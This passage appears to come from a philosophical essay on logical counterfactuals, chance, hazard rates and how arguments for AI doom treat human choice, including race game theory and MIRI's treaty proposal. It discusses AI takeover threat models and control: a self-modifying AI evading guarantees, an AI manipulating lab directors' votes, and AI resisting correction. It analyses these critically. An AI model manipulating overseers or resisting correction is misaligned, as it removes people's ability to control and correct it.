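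Soares and Fallenstein see two problems with this. The diagram needs a single point that represents the agent's action, but a real agent consists of transistors or neurons, and it may be spread over several machines. And the method ignores connections that are logical and not causal. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
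|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 2 | You get 0 |
| You defect | You get 3 | You get 1 |

Neither program's action causes the other's, so if we intervene on one program's action, the other program still cooperates with the same probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting looks better whatever p is. But identical programs given the same problem must do the same thing, so they either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each. Many decision theorists still think defecting is rational. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, and would intervene on the output of the program that both players run, which changes both actions.

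To reason about an action it will not take, a deterministic agent has to ask what would happen if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give. This is logically impossible, not just physically impossible, as it would be for 7 to be even. Philosophers call such a question a counterpossible, and AI researchers often call it a logical counterfactual. Some counterpossibles seem to have sensible answers. For example, the encryption that protects the internet relies on some problems being hard to solve although their answers are easy to check. We can describe what would go wrong if there were no such problems, and the description would still seem right if somebody proved that there are. But in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that was suitable for making decisions.

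In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents that treat their own actions as evidence. The agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each agent considers many possible universes that contain it and gives simpler ones a higher probability. Since similar agents tend to act alike, an agent facing a copy of itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates. The paper proves that the agents' predictions converge to the truth if the real universe is among those they consider. But an agent that is nearly certain of what it will do can judge its other actions only by what happens in the unlikely universes where it takes them, and these may differ from the real one in other ways.

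### Doing without logical counterfactuals

In the same discussion of *Decision Theory*, Shmi, the commenter who thinks there are no objective decisions, asked why an agent that knows its own action would reason about taking another. Shmi thought the agent would instead be reasoning about someone almost identical who makes a different choice. Garrabrant agreed and asked how to do that.

One answer is that there are no facts about what would have happened, only the actions that agents take and the observations they make. An agent that has not yet decided doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary conditionals such as "if I take the ten, I get 10". Once it knows what it does, the conditionals about its other options become empty, but by then it no longer needs them. But an observer who can predict the agent has only the empty conditionals, so she can't say whether it chose well. The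 five-and-ten problem also returns if the agent becomes certain of its action too early.

A second answer is that if the agent had acted differently, its code would have been different. Suppose a robot reads its own code and then turns left, as the code dictates. If it had turned right, it would have had different code and read that instead. Nothing logically impossible is involved, because the right turn comes from a different program.

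This requires the past to be different too, since the programmers would have written something else. Drescher accepts this kind of connection. He supposes that the universe is deterministic and asks whether its state a billion years ago was one that leads to him raising his right hand today. He can't change or cause that state. Yet if he raises his hand, the state was of that kind, and if he doesn't, it wasn't, so he thinks he has a choice about whether it was. This resembles Lewis's weak sense of being able to make a proposition false.

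A more practical worry is that a world where the agent's code is different may also differ in other ways. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that turning left earns a reward of 10 and turning right earns 5. The worlds in which its code now sends it right might be strange ones where turning right earns 100, but the robot would be foolish to turn right for that reason. Likewise, if people stop building dangerous AI in some other world, they may always have been more careful there, and might survive for reasons unrelated to stopping.

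### A formal proof of your own decision

Suppose a superintelligence hands you a formal proof of what you are about to do, and you can check every step. In *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, Vladimir Nesov argues that it has not taken the decision from you. You can decide to ignore the proof and do something else. If you are that sort of agent, the situation in which you receive a correct proof and it comes true never arises. Only if you defer to such proofs does the proof become the reason for what you do. It is easy to write a program that reads a prediction of its output and then outputs something else, and nobody can show that program a correct prediction. (How people respond to a published prediction of doom is a separate matter.)

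One reader objected that the superintelligence could search for a proof that correctly predicts what you will do after reading it. Another compared the situation to boiling a kettle, where you control whether the water boils without controlling the individual exchanges of heat. A superintelligence that always chose what you saw and heard might control you in the same way, even if each decision came from your own reasoning.

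Nesov replied that if manipulation is strong enough, you are no longer there to make the decision. That seems hasty, because people who fall for a skilful fraud still decide to hand over their money. His argument works better for prediction than for control. If someone derives from physics that a laboratory's directors will vote to continue, the directors still decide, just as a pupil still does her own sum when the teacher already knows the answer. But if an AI arranged everything the directors saw to get them to vote to continue, it would share the blame for the result.

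### The "if" that a proof of doom needs

A useful proof of doom needs a conditional about an action's consequences that holds whether or not anyone takes the action. Its author must therefore derive those consequences without any premise implying that people won't take it. The actuary in the pension example works from payments and investment returns, without needing to assume that the trustees will refuse to raise contributions. The proof that the falling man lands on the blades depends on gravity and the size of the field, not on a prediction of how he will wave his arms.

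The conditional "if people stop, doom follows" is empty if the premises that prove it would also prove "if people stop, humanity survives". The same test applies to a warning that succeeds. Once people have stopped for good, "if people continue, doom follows" is true as a material conditional even if the AI would have been harmless. Showing that the warning was right would require evidence about what the AI would have done.

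The meaning of "if" also depends on the tense of the verb. Suppose somebody has built a superintelligence, and nobody knows who. "If the leading laboratory didn't build it, another one did" is certainly true, but "If the leading laboratory hadn't built it, another one would have" may be false, because the others may have been years behind or ready to give up. An argument that stopping one laboratory is useless depends on the second statement.

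For many questions about doom, an intervention on a causal model is good enough. An engineer can ask what would happen to a system if its operators cut the power, without needing a theory of impossible worlds. The unsettled cases are those in which other agents predict or resemble the one choosing. Suppose two rival laboratories each let a copy of the same program decide whether to halt, and doom follows unless both halt. If we intervene on one copy's action, the other laboratory does not halt, so "if this laboratory halts, doom follows" is true. If we intervene on the output of the program they share, both laboratories halt, and the same sentence is false. Drescher says his view still needs a convincing theory of what would be true if an agent acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein are not sure that a satisfactory general theory of counterpossibles exists, or even that the questions it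 would answer are meaningful.

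## What chance adds to a proof

On the small map of the future, each action leads to exactly one next state. The sceptic also asked about a universe with low-level chance. Such chance would not by itself help anyone prevent doom, and it would usually make doom harder to prove.

### Chance and control

Suppose an AI system has become dangerous and an operator can reach a switch that cuts its power. If she presses it, humanity survives, and if she doesn't, doom follows. If a random fault disables the switch one time in ten, pressing it lowers the probability of doom from 100 percent to 10 percent, so the fault slightly reduces her control. Randomness in her brain that stops her hand from moving one time in ten has the same effect. Randomness in a distant star doesn't affect her control.

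In a doomed state, a random fault might still crash the AI in time to prevent disaster. If that fault is equally likely whatever people do, it improves their chances without giving them any more control over the outcome.

Randomness can help against an opponent who predicts you. In rock, paper, scissors, you may do better by rolling a die than by following your habits. But a deterministic list of moves works just as well if your opponent can't foresee it, so the benefit comes from her inability to predict you.

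The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* describes two objections to the idea that free choices require chance. One is the problem of luck. Suppose a woman decides to steal, although until that moment there was a chance that she would not. Then another possible world matches ours up to her decision, but there she decides not to steal. Nothing about her beforehand explains the difference, so it seems to be luck. The other is that chance adds nothing of value that a deterministic world could not contain.

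The philosopher Alfred Mele has developed a theory in which chance enters earlier, while the woman is deliberating. Which considerations occur to her may be random, but her judgement then settles what she does. Mele argues that she loses little control over the decision this way and gains "ultimate control", meaning that nothing outside her guaranteed the decision in advance. An incompatibilist may well value ultimate control, but it concerns where her decision came from and would not make the operator's switch any more effective.

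### Many worlds

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. The branches together develop deterministically, and events look random only to people inside one of them. In an online discussion of AI risk, a commenter argued that on this view nobody can shift reality towards the better branches by making wiser decisions about AI. According to the commenter, the outcome was settled when the universe began, and people act as they were always going to until they discover it. Someone replied that they could still choose between two actions and steer the world towards the results of their choice. Another reply was that theories with genuine chance are in the same position, except that a few events are random.

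The commenter answered that people's deliberations and the outcome have a common cause, so there are no facts of the form "if we do this, the world ends up like that". A falling barometer and a storm also have a common cause, and you can't prevent the storm by holding the needle up. But if the operator presses her switch, the power goes off because she pressed it, whether or not physics is deterministic. The commenter also noted that people tend to think of a world with chance as "not set in stone" and open to their influence. Chance alone doesn't justify this view, since nobody controls the coin flips.

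A related worry is that if everything possible happens, people make every possible decision, including the disastrous ones. One reply in *Many worlds strongly implies that you make all possible decisions* is that a well-designed computer will factorise a number correctly in every one of thousands of branches. People are less reliable than computers, but a laboratory with good reasons to stop and sound procedures for acting on them could stop in nearly all branches. A good choice in one branch also doesn't force a bad one in another. According to *seq rerun living in many worlds*, a discussion of an essay by Yudkowsky, people's choices control the future of their own world, not another's.

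### From certainty to probability

We can change one line of the small map so that everything people do in Built leads to Doom with probability 0.8 and to a new state, Safe, with probability 0.2. "Always continue" then leads to doom with probability 0.8 instead of with certainty, and no stronger conclusion follows from these premises. The proof is as rigorous as before, but it is harder to refute. If people followed this policy and survived, they would know that the original map was wrong, but they couldn't rule out the new one, because they might just have been lucky.

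Chance doesn't weaken a proof if it affects only when or how doom comes, because doom still follows. A proof can also get close to certainty if people have to run a risk again and again.

### Surviving one year after another

The hazard is the probability that doom occurs in a period, given survival up to then. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the probability of surviving n years is:

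S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If every hazard is below 1, S(n) tends to zero exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. An infinite sum is enough because 1 − h is never more than e^(−h). S(n) is therefore never more than e^(−H), where H is the sum of the first n hazards, and e^(−H) tends to zero as H grows without limit.

Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Then from some year onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than a half. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so people who reach that year have a better than even chance of surviving for ever. Humanity also has some chance of reaching that year, because no single hazard is 1.

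| Hazard | Survival after 100 years | After 500 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 36.6% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each year | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 94.9% | 93.4% | 0 |

The hazard that falls by a tenth comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, as quoted in *what is existential security*. Ord uses centuries instead of years and counts permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. His hazards add up to only 0.1. Statisticians call the share that survives indefinitely the "cure fraction", according to *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021).

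Dividing 1 percent by the number of the year gives hazards of 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.33 percent and so on. They fall towards zero so slowly that their sum grows without limit, which makes doom certain in the long run. Even so, for more than 12,000 years survival is likelier with these hazards than with the ones that fall by a tenth each year. The chance of survival stays above 50 percent for more than 10²⁹ years, long after the stars would have gone out.

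A constant hazard can be harmless for the same reason. *what is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years.

A probability of 1 is not quite a guarantee. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, describes such cases using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. He writes that if you toss a coin for ever, it is "a near certainty, but not guaranteed" that tails will come up at some point. Similarly, with a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, doom has probability 1 on the standard theory, but AF doom is false because there is a path on which people survive every year.

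### Does "could" become "will"?

A forum writer argued that competition between AI developers would lead to human extinction. A critic told him he had shown only that it could. He replied that "could" becomes "will" given enough time, and compared the situation to a skyscraper being built on sand. He said you can know that it will fall without knowing the wind speed or the date.

He is right about any hazard that stays above some fixed level, however low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make this point in *Existential Risk and Growth* about extinction and equally complete, permanent losses of human welfare. In their model, long-term survival is possible if and only if the total risk over all time is finite. Stopping technological progress would therefore not make long-term survival possible if existing technology carried a constant risk.

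But some dangers come only once. A patient could die during an operation, but if she survives it, waiting longer won't change that. The writer's principle also applies to good outcomes. Suppose that each year brings a 1 percent chance of doom and a 2 percent chance that people make themselves permanently safe. Either could happen, but only one will, and the probability that it is doom is one in three.

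An uncertain estimate of risk also implies a better chance of long-term survival than a constant hazard with the same first-year risk, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose you think it equally likely that AI carries a risk of 2 percent a year or no risk at all. Your estimate for the first year is 1 percent. If the risk were a constant 1 percent a year, the probability of surviving 100 years would be 37 percent. Under your estimate it is 57 percent, and it never falls below 50 however long you wait, because the longer people survive, the more reason you have to think that there was no danger.

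The writer did argue that the danger would persist because competition rewards reckless companies. A critic answered that AI companies already censor their models under social pressure, even though this makes the models perform worse. That is a fair counterexample to the claim that competition always outweighs other pressures, though pressure that gets companies to censor offensive language may not be enough to stop a race.

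Ord suggests that hazards might keep falling because better institutions and a better understanding of the risks would protect every later century as well as this one, and because there may be only so many dangerous technologies to invent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies would be willing to give up more for safety. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that today's risks are temporary. So it is not clear that hazards will fall fast enough, but anyone who claims that what could happen will happen has to show that hazards won't fall fast enough to prevent it.

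A system can become safer even if its parts do not. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) imagines somebody who stores a file on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, replacing any that fail. If each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, independently of the others, the file has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But if there is any constant risk of losing all the drives at once, that chance is zero. Colonies on other planets might similarly protect humanity from asteroids, but not from an AI that could follow people there.

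### The perpetual safety machine

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asked the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy how likely it was that superintelligent AI would destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answered that controlling it is like building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

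In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break his argument into premises. One is that permanent control would require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. Another is that the AI would keep modifying itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it would last. A third is that there would be no second chance after a fatal mistake.

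This is a good argument that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Eubanks reaches a similar conclusion from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. He argues that no general method can therefore determine whether a self-modifying system will ever drop its rule against destroying itself. But he adds that people may still be able to predict what a particular system will do.

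A system without a safety guarantee might never fail. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, but no known law sets a minimum hazard, or yearly chance of doom, for AI. Yampolskiy therefore needs evidence that the hazard won't fall fast enough to leave a lasting chance of survival. For doom to be nearly certain within a century, the hazard would also have to be high. A constant hazard would have to be about 4.5 percent a year to reduce the chance of survival to 1 percent by then.

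The argument is more worrying if the periods are short. Suppose an AI rewrites itself many times a day, and each new version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing doom. The probability of survival is 37 percent after a thousand versions and 0.7 percent after five thousand, a number the AI might reach in only a few months. This calculation still assumes that later versions are as risky as earlier ones.

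Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, argued on the same podcast that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Koçak and colleagues trace his disagreement with Yampolskiy partly to differing views on how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. People who survive a failure can lower the hazard by learning from it and making the next version safer, but this can't happen if the first serious failure kills everyone.

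*Designing for perpetual control* considers the possibility that only a tiny fraction of the ways such a machine could modify itself are safe. Doom would then be likely if the machine chose among all of them at random. But if its designers or its own checks favoured the safe modifications, the machine might be more likely than not to choose one of them.

### The ice cube and the lottery ticket

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for near certainty without relying on risks that build up over time. They call a prediction an "easy call" when the outcome is clear even though nobody can predict the path to it. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. One is that you will not win the lottery, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. The other is that an ice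 cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. In cases like the ice cube, they write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

The ice can melt without low-level chance. Even if every molecule follows deterministic laws, nearly all the arrangements of molecules that look like an ice cube in hot water become slightly cooler water. The exceptions are so rare that nobody will ever see one.

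"Nearly all" only makes sense given a way of weighting the possibilities. Physicists have a standard weighting for arrangements of molecules, which fits the laws of motion and has passed a vast number of tests. In a lottery, the weighting comes from the machine that mixes the balls. If it draws six numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 combinations, all equally likely. (Someone who bought one ticket for every weekly draw would win eventually, but would have to wait about 270,000 years on average.)

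For doom to be an easy call in the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares need to justify a weighting of the ways things could go after somebody builds superintelligence, and give a reason to think that nearly all the weight is on those that end in doom. It is not enough for most of the possibilities to end badly, as most of the 18 policies on the small map do.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim of this kind about an AI's goals. They say that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly role, and that most of them would have bad or even fatal results if it pursued them hard. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, compare this to being suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say that perhaps most of the possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but that without specific evidence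 it is implausible that she wants to poison everyone.

The cookie example is a good objection to counting goals, but it offers little reassurance about AI. People trust their colleagues because they have long experience of other people, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Quirk finds the book persuasive on a related point, that it is not obvious that everything will be fine.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that training makes an AI's goals fairly predictable, because it adjusts every parameter directly, whereas evolution could shape human brains only through genes. They compare the AI to a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest, who will very probably condemn it too. They expect AI to improve gradually, so that developers can find and correct mistakes. If they are right, the ice cube is a poor analogy, because nobody redirects molecules that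 start to go the wrong way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections must work before an AI becomes powerful enough to resist them.

Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to. These two claims need different kinds of support. The book also treats it as an easy call that Stockfish, a chess program, will beat you. You can be confident of this without knowing whether you would lose most possible games, because Stockfish chooses moves that win. If a superintelligence set out to destroy humanity, its victory might be an easy call for the same reason. But Stockfish's developers chose its goal, so we can't infer from its skill what goals training would give a superintelligence. To make those goals an easy call, Yudkowsky and Soares would need something like the physicists' weighting, which nobody has.

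## How arguments for AI doom treat human choice

Even if nobody could resist a superintelligence, someone would have to build it first, so an argument for doom needs premises about people as well as AI. Some writers assume that people will act in a certain way and ask what follows. Others derive what people will do from their incentives, and others leave most human action out of the argument.

### If anyone builds it

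In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make doom conditional on a single act, building superintelligence. They write that if any group does this "using anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They add that the situation "is not hopeless", because nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it.

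On the small map of the future, this means that Built is a doomed state but Now is not. A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, applies the same reasoning to a race between laboratories. It argues that it makes no difference whether well-meaning people win, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend. But it also says that stopping is "not impossible" and might not even be very hard.

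People could avoid meeting the book's condition by not building superintelligence, or by building it much later, with different methods and a far better understanding of what they were doing. The map has no state for a superintelligence that people know how to control. If research during a pause could lead to such a superintelligence, people would not have to stay in Pause forever.

The phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" is vague. Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligence in 2035 with a new training method, and everyone survives. Yudkowsky and Soares could say the method was nothing like current techniques, and a critic could say it resembled them. As with "significantly different actions", Yudkowsky and Soares need to say in advance which methods they mean, without using survival as the test.

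*Book Review* accepts the condition but would put "probably" before "dies", which changes a claim about every path from Built into a claim about most of them. A December 2025 review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven. The open questions it lists include what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI, which matters because methods and understanding could change a great deal by then.

### The charge of inevitability

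Soon after the book came out, Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong about "doom being inevitable". He thought presenting it as a foregone conclusion would not help solve the problem. He cited 2022 estimates in which AI researchers and people with strong forecasting records put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 to 3 percent.

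Critics replied that Yudkowsky and Soares deny in about four places that doom is inevitable, and that their book's title begins with "If". One critic assumed that Robinson had not read the book. Someone else answered that the book treats doom as nearly inevitable once anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that moderates such as Robinson reject even this. Others doubted that Robinson had meant this weaker, conditional claim, since he could easily have written that safe superintelligence is impossible. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky seemed to call doom inevitable in an earlier essay, *Death with Dignity*.

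In contrast to Robinson, reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, were less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about delaying superintelligence until it is safe.

Robinson misdescribed the book, but he and its authors do disagree. Let "built" mean that someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Ignoring other routes to doom:

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom | built)

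The last term is the probability of doom given that someone builds it. A person could put this at 95 percent and still think doom unlikely overall, because she is confident that people will stop. So the forecasters' 3 percent alone doesn't contradict the book. But anyone who accepted both figures would have to think there is only about a 3 percent chance that superintelligence will be built this way by 2100, which looks far too low when several large companies are trying to build it. The main disagreement is probably about P(doom | built).

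### A treaty as evidence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, have drafted a treaty to prevent AI doom. They would have little reason to do so if they thought doom would come whatever anyone did. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

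Their main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train an AI:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement with fifteen articles, the first modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The agreement would prohibit new training runs as large as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It would also stop anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

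Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if countries put it into effect today. They accept that it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and would create some risk of authoritarian control, but they think racing would be worse. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, so they treat stopping as a workable option that governments probably won't take soon. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes a weaker claim. Its preamble states the parties' conviction that such measures "will reduce the chance of human extinction".

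The proposal is good evidence of what these researchers believe, but not that a halt would succeed. The proposal also states a more precise condition than the book does. An inspector can tell whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations without knowing whether the resulting AI is dangerous. But someone writing a proof of doom couldn't simply use this threshold, because Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous AI, and they set the limit low as a precaution.

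### When competition leaves nobody able to stop

*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, the first chapter of *Driven to Extinction*, is much bleaker. Its writer expects Yudkowsky's title to carry an implied "unless", and tries to rule out any such exception. The writer argues that a company that takes time over safety will lose to one that doesn't, and a government that slows down will give a rival the advantage. If governments agreed on a ban, each would suspect the others of working on AI in secret and would do so itself. The writer concludes that nobody will stop and that the AI that wins the race will be unsafe. The writer expects this to end in extinction, or with AI permanently controlling the survivors.

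The argument depends on a claim about an equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. It doesn't depend on determinism, although the writer calls this process "the deterministic unfolding of cause and effect". Suppose you run one of two rival laboratories that must each decide whether to stop or race. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to you, and your rival faces the same choice.

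| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns each laboratory one point more than stopping, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if they both stopped. Low-level randomness in the directors' brains would not change these incentives. Determinism does not guarantee them either, since a deterministic world could also contain companies that profit from being careful.

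An agreement can change the payoffs. If it penalizes racing by 2 points, racing is worth 2 when your rival stops and −1 when your rival races. Stopping is now better in both cases, so the equilibrium changes without any change in the laws of nature.

The writer expects governments and companies to break any ban in secret, but a ban can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Since racing gains 1 point, stopping is better on average if the chance of detection times the penalty is more than 1. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, a penalty of more than 4 points is enough.

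A penalty won't deter a country that expects to escape it by building AGI first. The writer thinks the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive military advantage, which might allow it to ignore sanctions. Inspectors would therefore have to find a secret project before it succeeded. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor chips and training runs, and that the coalition be allowed to disrupt a project if necessary. Soares told The Spectator that countries should be ready to back a treaty with military force.

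Whether inspectors could find such a project is partly an engineering question. The writer argues that nuclear weapons need uranium and centrifuges, whereas AI needs only knowledge, code and computing power, which will get cheaper. Scher and colleagues reply that the most advanced AI still needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies are involved in making. They agree that verification could become harder the longer countries wait. The blog post *On Inevitability* adds that only the United States and China are in the AI race, whereas Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland, none of which has nuclear weapons today, all once wanted them. An agreement therefore looks feasible to enforce now, but may not remain so.

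The first table also fits badly with the writer's own conclusion. If superintelligence destroys everyone no matter who builds it, there is no prize for building it first. With doom worth 0, the table becomes:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 0 | 0 |

The laboratories now have an equilibrium in which both stop, because either would lose everything by starting to race. They also still have one in which both race, because neither can save itself by stopping alone. Each might keep racing only because it expects the other to. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has suggested that he is racing because he believes the race would happen without him.

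The writer claims that even if every chief executive accepted the danger, the market would force them to keep building. In the second table, this is true only if the executives expect their rivals to continue or care more about their companies than about survival. An agreement could change what they expect of their rivals by giving each company good reason to believe that the others had stopped.

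The writer also moves too quickly from what one company can do to what humanity can do. At a concert where everyone is standing, nobody can get a better view by sitting down, but everyone could see just as well if they all sat. Similarly, a company may face doom under every policy it could choose if its rivals keep racing, but humanity's options include policies under which all the companies stop. The writer accepts this, and describes a global moratorium enforced by all governments as "the only meaningful solution".

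The writer then calls such a moratorium "effectively impossible". This seems to mean that governments are very unlikely to agree to it, not that it would fail if they did. That may be a good prediction. One critic of MIRI's treaty argued that the United States and China would not risk war over AI unless they thought doom almost certain, and that they won't think so while experts disagree. If the critic is right, doom may be predictable, as an amateur's loss to a grandmaster is. But it isn't forced, and the prediction depends on political evidence that could change.

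### Scenarios without opposition

Some writers describe a slower danger called gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more of the economy, culture and government to AI until they can no longer take back control. In these scenarios, permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe even if people survive it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two arguments for AI doom. In the first, by Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces workers, floods culture with its own content and runs an efficient state in which citizens have no say. In the second, Kasirzadeh describes manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations that slowly combine until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

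He attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. This differs from determinism about physics, the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, though the two are easy to confuse. Technological determinism could be false even if determinism about physics were true, because the past and the laws of nature might settle that people will resist a technology and defeat it.

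Jedlička mainly objects that feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse. For example, people who lose their jobs to AI also lose political influence, which makes it easier for companies to replace more of them. But those workers may also strike, or vote for parties that promise to restrict AI. Jedlička thinks a realistic scenario should include such reactions.

The scenarios contain some discussion of resistance. Jedlička reports that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent it. They compare the position people might end up in to that of "cattle in an industrial farm".

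*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a gradual scenario in which people do resist. Starting in 2030, robots take over nearly all jobs, and AI systems hold elected office in some countries. Landowners then earn more from solar panels than from crops, and food runs short. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and the robots greatly outnumber them. The robots kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others starve.

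These protests come too late to work. In the years before them, people argue about whether robots deserve rights, but Critch and Tsimerman describe no organised attempt to keep robots out of jobs or public office. Jedlička's objection applies to this period, when people could still have changed the outcome. Critch and Tsimerman do say they are presenting possibilities that people can work to avoid, not inevitable events.

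Jedlička's historical examples only partly support him. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Both show that people resist technologies that threaten their livelihoods, but he concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 is a better example because it won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers.

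Resistance could also fail because other people oppose it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI companies, in conflict with groups that have lost out. Including resistance therefore adds possible outcomes, some of them violent.

A scenario in which nobody resists can show that doom is possible, since one path to doom is enough. Showing that doom is likely requires explaining why people would not resist, or why their resistance would fail. AI-equipped security forces would be one explanation, but people might object before anyone had built them.

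Jedlička also criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI keeps improving itself until it reaches a technological singularity, the point at which humans can no longer control its progress. Ishizaki and Sugiyama state that they assume "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Their result is therefore conditional, and a government shutting down the AI would not refute it.

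### Is MIRI's account fatalistic?

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three camps talk about AI risk, using one text to represent each. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people worried about extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen represents people who want faster progress, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms. The paper asks what future each text describes, what social order and values it supports, what role it gives to science and technology, and how much power over AI's development it attributes to people.

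On the last question they call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic". They find a kind of determinism in the other two texts as well:

| Text | What it expects | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI disempowers or destroys humanity | A worldwide halt |
| Andreessen | Technology and markets make people better off | Regulation and collective oversight |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | Community resistance and reform |

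"Fatalistic" is the wrong word for these texts because each names something people could do to change the outcome, as the last column shows. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves write that MIRI expects catastrophe "unless" there is drastic intervention, so even in their description the outcome depends on what people do.

MIRI writes in one heading that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. It puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if there is no such response soon. It asks governments to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down advanced AI projects or ban them. Governments would have to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a few monitored sites and agree in advance on who could order a shutdown.

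The text comes closest to fatalism when it discusses how long a halt would need to last. MIRI thinks researchers might need several generations to learn how to control superintelligence, and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that much time. This very pessimistic judgement is about how long people are likely to hold off building superintelligence, and it leaves open that they could hold off long enough.

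Oldenburg and Papyshev's better criticism is that MIRI treats a global halt as the only response that could work. MIRI does reject several others, saying that oversight by the United States and a few allies would be too little and that even a well-funded crash programme would probably not find a safe design in time. In the terms used for conditional proofs, MIRI makes a nearby-policies claim with a very large N, which includes almost every policy short of a worldwide halt. A critic can refute this claim by finding one milder policy that would work.

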